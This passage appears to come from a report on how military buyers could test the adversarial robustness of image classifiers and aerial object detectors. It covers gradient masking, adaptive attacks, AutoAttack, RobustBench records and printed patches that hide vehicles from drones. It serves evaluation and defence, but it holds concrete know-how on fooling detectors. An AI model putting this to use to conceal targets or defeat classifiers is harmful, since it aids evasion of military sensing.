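No later re-evaluation appears to match the scale of the 2020 study, but smaller studies have had mixed results. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran several adaptive attacks on defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One compression model had only masked its gradients and proved vulnerable. Two others, which rebuild more realistic images, lost little accuracy under attack. However, at the larger perturbation budget of 16/255, an attack using approximate gradients sometimes beat one using the true gradients, which suggests that these two models also mask their gradients to some extent.

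Gradient masking also occurs in models that nobody has tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined classifiers that read marks on voting papers. Some were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero at the computer's limited numerical precision, which left standard attacks with no gradient to follow. A modified loss function fixed this. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a model built entirely from ordinary differentiable parts. A military supplier could therefore report a misleadingly high robustness score in good faith, and an inspector reading the design might see nothing suspicious.

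*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shows how loosely researchers can still use the term "adaptive". It tests a new defence against two adaptive attacks and reports the stronger attack's result as the worst case. One of the attacks averages over randomness, but the defence's distortion is the same on every run, and the paper itself notes that averaging can't remove such a distortion. An attacker with the defence's code would probably start by trying to undo the distortion.

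Adversarial training is still the main empirical defence that survives re-evaluation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, doesn't transfer between threat models and reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call robustness to small pixel changes "largely unsolved".

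### Warning signs that a tester can check

An acceptance tester who can't design a new attack can still check whether a reported score is believable. Athalye et al. and the 2019 guide by Carlini et al. suggest comparing results that must fall in a certain order if the attack's search is working. The table also includes a more recent check that uses planted weaknesses.

| Check | Expected result | Defence that failed the check |
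|---|---|---|
| Compare black-box and white-box attacks | White-box attacks do at least as much damage | Thermometer encoding: 80% under its developers' white-box attack, 67% under a transfer attack |
| Raise the pixel budget to an extreme | Accuracy falls to guessing or below | Error-correcting codes: nearly 40% at half the brightness scale |
| Search for longer | Accuracy falls, then levels off | Ensemble diversity: still falling long after its developers stopped |
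| Try random changes | They find nothing that the gradient search missed | A classifier built on generative models: a few thousand random tries took accuracy below 50% after longer gradient searches had failed |
| Plant a weakness near every image | The attack finds nearly all of them | Ensemble everything everywhere: the original attack found 60% |

The extreme-budget check needs no judgement. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness scale can turn every photograph into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. The developers of the error-correcting defence had published a curve showing 40% accuracy at this budget, and cited it as evidence that they weren't masking gradients.

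Longer searches can expose two faults in a test. If a hundred small steps lower accuracy no more than one large step does, the search is stuck. If accuracy is still dropping when the test ends, the testers stopped too soon.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to trust. The tester plants weaknesses by replacing the classifier's last layer with one trained so that every test image has a misclassified neighbour within the perturbation budget. An attack that misses some of them is too weak to trust. The tester also runs a purely random attack to see whether the planted weaknesses were too easy to find. This is probably the most useful check for a contract, because it tests the attack instead of the defence and produces a number.

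Passing every check proves much less than failing one. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published tests of a detector reported to catch 71% of altered images, then built an attack that it never caught. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass their whole checklist. A contract could let the buyer reject a test report that fails one of the checks, but a clean report shouldn't count as proof of robustness.

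### What a contract could require

Most of the thirteen defences from 2020 would have satisfied a contract that required only "testing against adaptive attacks". "Adaptive" describes how well somebody tried to break the defence, which a contracting officer can't inspect directly. But under Athalye and colleagues' definition, the attacker also designs the attack after the developer has fully specified the defence, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. A contract can enforce when the attack is designed and what access the attacker has to the defence.

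To enforce the timing, the supplier would deliver a final version before the attackers begin. Any later change to the defence would require a new attack, as retraining does, and the contract should specify who pays for it.

Attackers need working code and the trained weights as well as a description of the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 papers on defences with public code and could get only 46 to work after a few hours' effort on each, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. In the 2018 study, the team spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. At that ratio, a buyer who paid for twelve weeks of testing on a defence without working code would get two weeks of attack. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide recommends providing a single command that runs the whole defence on one image, which a buyer could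 easily add to a list of deliverables.

A minimum effort is harder to specify. Athalye and colleagues think it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power, since a defence that takes ten times longer to break is no more robust. But testing has to end at some point, and hours or steps alone are poor measures of effort. The contract could instead require attackers to continue until doubling the search lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point and the attack finds, say, 95% of planted weaknesses. It should also require at least one attack of a different type, because the accuracy of the ensemble diversity defence levelled off at 10% under one attack and fell to zero under another.

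The attackers should also be independent of the supplier. Most of the developers in the 2020 study had attacked their own defences and failed to break them. Nothing suggests that they cheated, but it is hard to spend months building something and then try equally hard to break it. A buyer could pay the attackers a bonus for each point of accuracy they remove, provided that a separate program checks that every image stays within the perturbation limit. The shortage of skilled people may be a bigger obstacle. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three re-evaluations and Florian Tramèr on the two later ones, and a program office can't assume that people with their experience will be available or hold a security clearance.

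Finally, the attackers should record what they tried, including what failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually described only the successful attack, so later developers couldn't learn how anyone had found it. A military buyer is unlikely to publish this log for a fielded system, but could share it with other program offices and with the team that attacks the next version. If someone breaks the classifier after acceptance, the log would also be evidence of what a reasonable inspection had covered.

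### The case for standard attacks

A supplier will object that all this makes the result depend on who the buyer hires. Standard automated attacks such as AutoAttack avoid that problem. AutoAttack has no settings to argue about, the supplier can run it before bidding, and both sides should get nearly the same score. It can also be strong. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found it very effective against a randomly chosen mixture of models that had appeared robust to ordinary projected gradient descent.

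A fixed attack can miss weaknesses peculiar to one defence. AutoAttack overstated the 2024 defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 points. Tramèr and colleagues found that it had only partly broken two of the four defences that both they and its developers had tested. They also found that it can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject altered images. They argue that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. A supplier could do so without realising it, by keeping whatever changes raise its score against that attack.

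Adaptive results may also be more repeatable than suppliers fear. Two groups attacked "ensemble everything everywhere" separately before writing up their work together. One group's attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and the other's to 13.8%; on CIFAR-100 the figures were 13.8% and 15.9%. This is a single case, and both attacks relied on removing the defence's combining rule. Still, the defence would have failed a contract's 70% threshold under either attack.

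A buyer can use both kinds of test, starting with AutoAttack. Suppose the vehicle classifier must keep 70% accuracy against a white-box attacker. If its accuracy under AutoAttack is 62%, it has failed, and the buyer doesn't need to hire specialists because a stronger attack can only lower the figure. If its accuracy is 75%, independent specialists attack it, and their result decides acceptance. The supplier can predict the AutoAttack result but not the specialists' result, and will probably charge for that risk.

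Automated agents might eventually reduce the work of adapting attacks to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* tested language-model agents by giving them a paper and its code and asking them to break the defence. The best agent broke 21% of real defences, while another broke 75% of simplified classroom versions but 13% of real ones. Those were early-2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. If agents improve enough, a contract could name an agent, its version and its computing budget, which would make an adaptive attack nearly as easy to specify as AutoAttack. A supplier could rehearse against the same agent, though, so the buyer would still want human attackers for the final test.

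## An image classifier's robustness score from 2018 to today

Adversarial training held up under the re-evaluations that broke most other defences. One classifier trained this way has a public record long enough to show how a robustness score changes over time. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT built it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The group published the weights in December 2017, and researchers have tried new attacks on them ever since.

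### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the photographs as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at a leading conference in 2018, looked for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each photograph an attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

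Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over photographs $x$ with labels $y$. The attacker solves the maximization, and the developer solves the minimization. The condition under the maximum keeps every change within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which is set to the usual 8 out of 255.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Within the budget, each number can take up to 17 values, which allows about $10^{3780}$ versions of one photograph, too many to find the worst by trying them all. Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst version with projected gradient descent. For each batch of photographs, they ran seven attack steps, moving each value by 2 per step, and then updated the weights on the altered photographs. This training takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training because each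 update needs seven extra passes through the network.

Attempts that used less computation failed. When the team trained a network against a one-step attack, it learned to handle that attack's narrow set of changes but had no resistance to the full attack, which searches for longer. Some small networks trained against the full attack gave the same answer for every image.

Their widest network got 87.3% of unaltered test photographs right, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack with full access to the weights, it got 45.8% right. The team called this "still far from satisfactory".

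### Three points in nine years

In July 2017 the group launched the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), inviting anyone to fool a network trained by the same recipe, apparently in a separate run. They kept the weights secret at first but published a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had swapped the model. A buyer could take the same precaution at almost no cost.

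Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, reported the lowest figure for this network. The whole record runs as follows:

| Date | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Transfer from a public copy, weights still secret | 63.39% |
| December 2017 | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | The same with ten random restarts | 45.21% |
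| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | FAB, which seeks the smallest change that fools the model | 44.51% |
| October 2019 | Gowal and colleagues' combined attack | 44.03% |
| March 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

Giving attackers the model's weights lowered the score from 63% to 47%. Better attacks then lowered it by another three points, or 301 of the 10,000 photographs. For the last improvement, Gowal and colleagues used up to 200,000 search steps on each photograph, while AutoAttack came within one photograph of their result with about 1,900 steps and 5,000 black-box queries.

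Other defences did much worse over the same period. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. All but one had lower accuracy than their developers had claimed. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The developers of two 2019 defences had claimed 68.7% and 66.9%, far above Mądry's 47%, but under AutoAttack the two scored 36% and 27%.

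### Why this model lost so little

Many of the defences that later failed had masked their gradients, so their first scores were high because the search for adversarial images got stuck. Adversarial training discourages masking because the developer runs that search on every training photograph and trains the network to classify the resulting images correctly. A network trained against a one-step search can still learn to make the search fail without becoming robust, but this is much harder with a seven-step search.

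Gowal and colleagues add a geometric reason why even a short search ends close to the worst case. Near an ordinary photograph, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behave almost linearly, so a direction that increases the loss at the start keeps increasing it up to the edge of the budget. They proved that, for a perfectly linear model, one search per wrong class always finds the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues had seen something similar when they started searches from 100,000 random points around a handful of photographs. The searches ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, and none found a point with a much higher loss.

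The remaining three points came mostly from repeating the search and aiming it better. Suppose that brightening a picture of a truck raises the score for "tank", but never enough within the budget to change the classifier's answer, while darkening it does produce "car". A search that starts from a brighter picture keeps raising the "tank" score and ends without finding an error. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by running a separate search for each wrong class, including "car".

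All this makes it unlikely that 44% will fall much further under the same budget, but nobody has proved a floor for this network.

### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. They start with a step size of twice the budget and check progress at preset iterations. They halve the step size and resume from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

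One of the two uses the standard loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed for over-confident networks, whose gradients round to zero as those of the ballot-paper classifiers did. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single answer. With $z_y$ the score of the true class and $z_{(1)}, z_{(3)}$ the highest and third-highest scores, the new loss is

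$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the scores are 10 for "truck", 6 for "tank" and 2 for "car", and the vehicle is a truck, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the loss. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn. One published defence had 89.5% accuracy under the standard loss and 0% under this variant.

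The third attack is FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all and makes random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. That matters most when they disagree:

| Model | Standard loss | New loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

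On Mądry's network, the three attacks that use gradients give results within half a point of each other, and the one that doesn't is weaker, as expected. On k-winners-take-all, the attack without gradients lowered accuracy the most, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. A buyer should therefore ask for the four separate figures as well as the combined one.

### RobustBench and its leaders

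RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, scores image classifiers with AutoAttack. It excludes some types of model to keep out defences that only obstruct gradient-based attacks. Its maintainers accept that adaptive attacks find weaknesses AutoAttack misses, but RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* calls them "very time-consuming" and impossible to standardise. The leaderboard therefore shows AutoAttack's result beside the "best known robust accuracy", which is lower when somebody has found a stronger attack, and ranks models by the lower figure.

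For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leaderboard on 2 April 2026 included these entries:

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large network trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with an added filtering step (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Smaller network from the same team as the leader | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
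| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |

The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed it first. Mądry's network ranked 29th in late 2020 with the same 44.04%. A contract requiring a top-thirty model on RobustBench would have become stricter every year, while one requiring a score of 44% would now allow a model 30 points behind the leader.

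### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues gave up about eight percentage points of clean accuracy to make their classifier more robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable and proved it for an artificial example.

In that example, each input has one sturdy feature that matches the true label with probability $p$, and the attacker can't reverse it. It also has many faint features, each barely better than a coin toss, which together identify the label almost perfectly. The attacker's budget is large enough to reverse all the faint ones. Then any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has

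$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on clean inputs can't exceed 19% under attack. A classifier that relies only on the sturdy feature gets 95% with or without an attack. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers accuracy under attack by at least 76 points. More training data wouldn't change this, because the tradeoff comes from the inputs themselves.

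A developer who must accept some trade-off would at least want to control it. Hongyang Zhang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues (2019) did this with a training method called TRADES, which splits the objective in two:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the model's output when an attacker alters the image, with KL measuring how far the two sets of class probabilities differ. Raising $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On RobustBench, the TRADES model has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, which is 2 points lower on clean accuracy and 9 points higher on robust accuracy than Mądry's network.

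Since then, both accuracies have risen together. On RobustBench, a 2019 model that used extra unlabelled photographs scores 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust, a 2023 model that used 50 million synthetic images scores 93.25% and 70.69%, and the 2024 leader scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The leader is only about one point below the leaderboard's ordinary model on clean photographs. The gap would probably be wider against an ordinary network of the same size, but most of the eight-point gap from 2017 evidently came from too little data and computation.

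In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer and colleagues, who also built the leading model, measured how robustness grows with network size, data and data quality, and projected a ceiling of about 90%. They estimated that people also level off near 90% on attacked photographs, because at 8/255 some changes alter what such a small picture shows. A buyer who required 95% on images like these would be asking for more than people are estimated to achieve. This ceiling applies only to this attack strength and image size, though, and a drone's camera produces much larger pictures.

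### Choosing between two classifiers

Suppose an air force can buy model A, which names 95% of vehicles correctly on clean images and none under attack, or model B, which manages 85% and 55%. If the enemy attacks a share $q$ of the images, the two are equally accurate when

$$0.95(1-q)=0.85(1-q)+0.55q$$

which gives $q = 0.10/0.65$, or about 15%. Above that, B is better. These invented numbers are close to the real choice in 2018 between an ordinary network and Mądry's. With the ordinary model and the leader on RobustBench in 2026, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 1.5%, so a buyer now needs much less fear of attack to prefer the robust model.

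But the calculation treats every image as equally likely to be attacked and equally important, and an enemy has no reason to cooperate with that. Imagine 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers, and an enemy that disguises only the launchers. Just 2% of the images are attacked, and average accuracy favours A by a wide margin:

| | Ordinary vehicles named correctly (of 980) | Launchers named correctly (of 20) | Average accuracy |
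|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 931 | 0 | 93.1% |
| Model B | 833 | 11 | 84.4% |

Model A makes 98 fewer mistakes on ordinary vehicles than Model B but misses 11 more launchers. Model B is the better purchase if missing a launcher is more than about nine times as harmful as misnaming a truck, which seems likely.

Even the estimate that B would find 11 launchers assumes that its 55% robust accuracy holds for every class. B could average 55% with 60% for trucks and 10% for launchers, and then it would find only two launchers. An enemy would try to learn which class is weakest. A buyer should therefore set a robust-accuracy threshold for each class that matters and test enough examples of each. If a test includes only 20 launchers and B classifies 11 correctly under attack, the 95% lower confidence bound on its robust accuracy for launchers is about 35%.

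Setting a minimum useful accuracy, as McCoppin and colleagues do, can reverse the choice again. If commanders would ignore a classifier that is right less than 70% of the time, B's 55% accuracy under attack is of no use, and A has the higher average whatever the value of $q$. In that case, it may be best to buy neither for use against a capable enemy.

Robustness also depends on the enemy's access to the model. In *RobustBlack*, white-box AutoAttack fooled an adversarially trained classifier of larger photographs 50.5% of the time, while none of twelve black-box attacks exceeded about 4%. The best black-box attack on an ordinary network succeeded 90% of the time. So if the weights stay secret, adversarial training can protect a classifier far better than its white-box score suggests. But a better-prepared attacker narrows the difference. Mądry's network kept 86% accuracy against images made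 on an ordinary copy and only 64% against images made on a separately trained robust copy.

### How fast an accepted figure ages

If a buyer had tested Mądry's network with the 20-step attack in December 2017 against a threshold of 45%, it would have passed with 47.04%, but a new attack would have put it below the threshold by August 2018. A buyer who accepted it in March 2020 against a 44% threshold, using AutoAttack, would still have a compliant model in April 2026. The network was the same in both cases, and most of the apparent decline in the first case came from a weak acceptance test.

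Later attacks have also lowered the measured robustness of other adversarially trained models only slightly. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents a faster search that stops early on images that are hard to break. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that caused more misclassifications than AutoAttack on every robust model its developers tried. Against the leading model for CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, the gain was one image in 10,000. Mądry's group also released a model for handwritten digits, and the attacks recorded in MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) lowered its accuracy under attack from 88.36% in August 2019 to 88.00% in August 2021.

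Defences that add something to an adversarially trained network age faster:

| Defence | Earlier figure | Best known in April 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% (AutoAttack) | 42.66% | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% (20-step attack) | 44.04% | 3.0 |
| MeanSparse added to the CIFAR-10 leader | 75.28% (AutoAttack) | 73.10% | 2.2 |
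| MeanSparse added to the CIFAR-100 leader | 44.78% (AutoAttack) | 42.25% | 2.5 |
| Neural ODE block added to a robust network | 71.28% (AutoAttack) | 64.20% | 7.1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% (developers' own test) | 7.40% | 45.0 |

MeanSparse replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average, and attackers got past it by approximating the gradient through that step. Its scores fell by two or three points, and in all three of its entries on the two leaderboards, the network ended up slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. The neural ODE block replaces part of the network with the solution of a differential equation, and attackers defeated it with images crafted against the underlying network.

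This suggests that the margin in an acceptance test should depend on the defence. For plain adversarial training measured with AutoAttack, a margin of one point above the threshold would have covered every later fall in the table. No sensible margin would have covered the fall in the k-winners-take-all score. When a defence adds a component to a network, the buyer could count only the underlying network's score until specialists have attacked the combination.

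These rates of decline apply only while the enemy stays within the budget. Mądry's network could keep its 44% for another nine years and still misread a photograph with a sticker in it. Tramèr and Boneh found that training against one type of change can make a model easier to fool with others.

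## Patches that hide aircraft and vehicles from detectors

An enemy can try to hide a missile launcher from a drone by laying a printed sheet on the launcher's roof, without needing to edit the drone's images. Researchers call the sheet an adversarial patch if a computer has optimised its pattern to mislead a model. In aerial surveillance the model is usually an object detector. Armed forces want detectors because drones record more images than people can examine, but analysts who look only at what the detector finds won't see a launcher that it misses.

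Three studies have tested such patches on overhead images. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) added simulated patches to pictures of aircraft. Most of the team worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and two worked at the Dutch defence ministry. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested printed patches for cars by filming them from above. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from RAND, a US research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, did the same with a jeep. All three assumed that the attacker had the detector's full details.

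| Study | Detector and target | Patch | Viewpoint | In simulation | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | YOLOv2, aircraft | 10% or 20% of the aircraft's length and width | Satellite and Google Earth images | Average precision of 37.8% or 5.6% | Not tested |
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3, cars | 1.19 × 0.84 m, on the roof | 40 m and 60 m up | Confidence down 71% and 88% | Confidence down 25% to 80% |
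| Zhang and colleagues | Three versions of Faster R-CNN, one jeep | One or more, on the jeep or along its route | Up to about 120 m | Detection near zero | No effect above about 30 m |

### Small patches on large aircraft

The Dutch team took the detector's own findings on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so its average precision, the usual score for detectors, was 100% by definition before anyone added a patch. The study measures what patches hide from the detector and leaves out any aircraft that the detector had already missed.

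A patch 10% as long and wide as the rectangle around an aircraft covers 1% of the rectangle's area, and would be 1.5 m across on an aircraft 15 m long and wide. A patch of this size lowered average precision to 94.0% when printed with random noise and to 37.8% when printed with the optimised pattern. Doubling the patch's length and width lowered the scores to 52.3% with noise and 5.6% with the pattern. Much of the larger patch's effect therefore came from covering part of the aircraft, as a tarpaulin would. An acceptance test should include a plain patch of the same size so that testers can distinguish vulnerability to attack from ordinary difficulty detecting partly hidden objects.

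One pattern worked on all types of aircraft in the images, so an air force could print a single design for its whole fleet. The patch's position and size mattered more than the type of aircraft. A patch beside the aircraft reduced average precision only from 99.0% to 83.3%. When the team shrank the large pattern to the small size, it lowered average precision by 24 points compared with noise, while the pattern designed at that size lowered it by 56 points.

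In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the simulated part of the car study with YOLOv3. Mean average precision fell from 56.2% to 6.0% with a roof patch, and to 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof. Even without a patch, simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light cut the score to 34.2%, so the buyer also needs to specify the weather for the test.

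Their results also show that the choice of measure can change which patch counts as strongest. They compared patches prepared with and without simulated weather, and concluded that the weather made the patches weaker, on the grounds that the detector's confidence fell less. But the patches prepared with weather lowered mean average precision more in every comparison, for example to 4.1% instead of 6.0% for the roof patch. If a contract specified "the strongest known patch" without naming the measure, the supplier and the buyer could justifiably pick different patches.

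### What happened to the patches outdoors

In Du and colleagues' simulations, the most effective patches were three strips, each 3.2 m long, on the ground around the car. They reduced the detector's confidence on a side street by 81%, against 71% for a patch on the roof. Outdoors, roof patches worked better, so a buyer who tested only in simulation would have prepared for the less effective attack. On the same street, roof patches reduced confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 57% for one car and 25% for the other. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips disrupt their effect, while a roof patch moves with the car.

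A patch can lower a detector's confidence without hiding the car. The team counted a detection when the score reached 0.5. The most effective patch in the car park lowers a car's score from 0.9 to about 0.19, so the detector misses it, but the least effective patch lowers it only to about 0.67, so the detector still finds it. The contract should therefore specify a count of missed vehicles at the threshold operators will use, with confidence as supporting information.

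The same white car, standing in the sun, lost 72% of its score on the street and 25% in the car park, where the camera was higher and the patch had a different pattern. The team left out some combinations of light, movement and patch because outdoor trials need aviation approval and staff. The whole experiment used three cars, so its 5,783 video frames with patches are repeated views of the same vehicles and can't be counted as 5,783 trials in a confidence calculation. If the patch had hidden all three cars perfectly, three successes in three trials would support only a claim that it hides at least 37% of such cars.

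Woo and Lee also present outdoor results, but their table repeats values it cites from Du and colleagues, so the two papers contain only one field trial.

Viewing angle also has a large effect. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested painted cars in a driving simulator against YOLOv3, again with full access to the model. At ground level, an ordinary car had a detection score of 97.6, and a car with an earlier camouflage design called FCA scored 93.4. From 45° above the horizon, the scores were 85.4 and 10.5. The camouflaged car averaged 52.6 over eight angles, which is far from its score at either of these two. At 60° even the ordinary car scored only 45.3, so the detector is unreliable there without any attack. Because drones look down on their targets, a buyer should set a threshold for each range of angles that the mission involves.

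All these outdoor tests used civilian vehicles. No public trial appears to have put a printed patch on a real military aircraft or launcher and flown a military drone over it. The Dutch team expected a printed version of its patch to work about as well as the simulated one, but the results for cars and the jeep give reasons to doubt this.

### Why RAND thought the danger smaller

In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces searching for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, while software screened the data. They considered only attacks that hide the asset and left decoys for later work. They assumed that the enemy would have to change the physical scene, since an enemy already inside the US network could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels.

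For the camera test, the team drove a jeep through desert and scrub while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). In simulation, the patches had cut detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, from about 100 feet (30 m), they made the detectors mark the jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera couldn't resolve the pattern and the detectors worked as before. The team concluded that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields, which would be practical only for targets that rarely move.

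Height alone is a poor guide, because what counts is how many pixels the patch fills. For a camera with $W$ pixels across and a viewing angle $\theta$, pointing straight down from height $h$, a patch of width $w$ fills

$$\frac{w\,W}{2h\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. With 1,920 pixels and an invented 60° lens, a 1.2 m patch fills about 66 pixels from 30 m and 17 from 120 m. A lens with four times the magnification would restore the 66. Du and colleagues' patches still worked at 40 m and 60 m, although their cameras, detector and patches were all different. They had also designed the patches on several hundred photographs of the same street or car park.

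The football-field estimate seems to overstate the difficulty for the attacker. A surveillance camera that can recognise a jeep from 25,000 feet must capture it in a reasonable number of pixels, and a roof patch covers the same share of those pixels from any height. But RAND's result shows that there is a range of distances at which the detector can still find the vehicle but the patch has blurred. The width of that range depends on the camera and the detector, so the buyer has to measure it.

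RAND also argued that even a patch that works on 99% of frames would fail against video, because at 30 frames a second the detector would still make a correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough to follow a vehicle. According to a footnote, this assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle in the same light, so the errors probably come in runs. In the extreme case, a patch could hide the vehicle throughout 99 flights and fail throughout the hundredth. The frame-by-frame rate would be 99% whether the correct detections were spread evenly or all fell in one flight, so an acceptance test should score whole passes of the drone.

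The team also objected that an enemy usually has easier options. In a test on software that identifies speakers from their voices, an optimised attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, but changing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Small metal reflectors, simulated on radar images, cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector to recognise vehicles under reflectors brought the score back to 56%. This is a good reason to include nets, mud and dummy shapes in the test, but a weaker reason to leave out patches, since an enemy will choose whichever method the defender has neglected.

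RAND expected a second kind of sensor to defeat most patches, because printed paper doesn't fool radar. That protection may be weaker when the second sensor is an infrared camera. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch meant to hide vehicles from detectors that combine visible and infrared images. On a collection of drone images, the patch succeeded 57.5% to 70.4% of the time, depending on the detector. RAND also warned that sensors can fail together, and pointed to the 2018 crash in which two of three sensor systems on an Uber test car failed to identify a pedestrian correctly.

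### How well an attack on a substitute carries over

According to RAND's summary, "high knowledge requirements" make attacks hard. But in the jeep test, the attacker had complete knowledge and the patch still failed when viewed from higher up, so the obstacle there was physical. In a separate experiment, RAND measured the value of knowledge directly by training a small image classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attacking it with five levels of information. Below the top level, the attacker had to train a substitute model and transfer the attack.

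| What the attacker has | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the classifier completely secret prevented 10 of the 73 percentage points of accuracy loss. When RAND blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. The classifier had no defenses, and RAND thought the unusual uniformity of its ten image classes might have made a good substitute model easy to build. An enemy trying to hide its own launchers would have some of the same advantage, because it can photograph them whenever it likes.

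Transfer between detectors is more uneven, and the studies use different measures. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage for people on several versions of YOLO other than the one it was made for. Average precision fell by 37% on average compared with ordinary reference patterns. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested patches made for Faster R-CNN on detectors of other designs. The detectors' confidence fell by an average of 39.1% when the team prepared and tested the patches digitally, and by 52.4% when it did both physically. These are substantial drops for dissimilar models, though a drop in confidence is weaker evidence of concealment than a missed detection.

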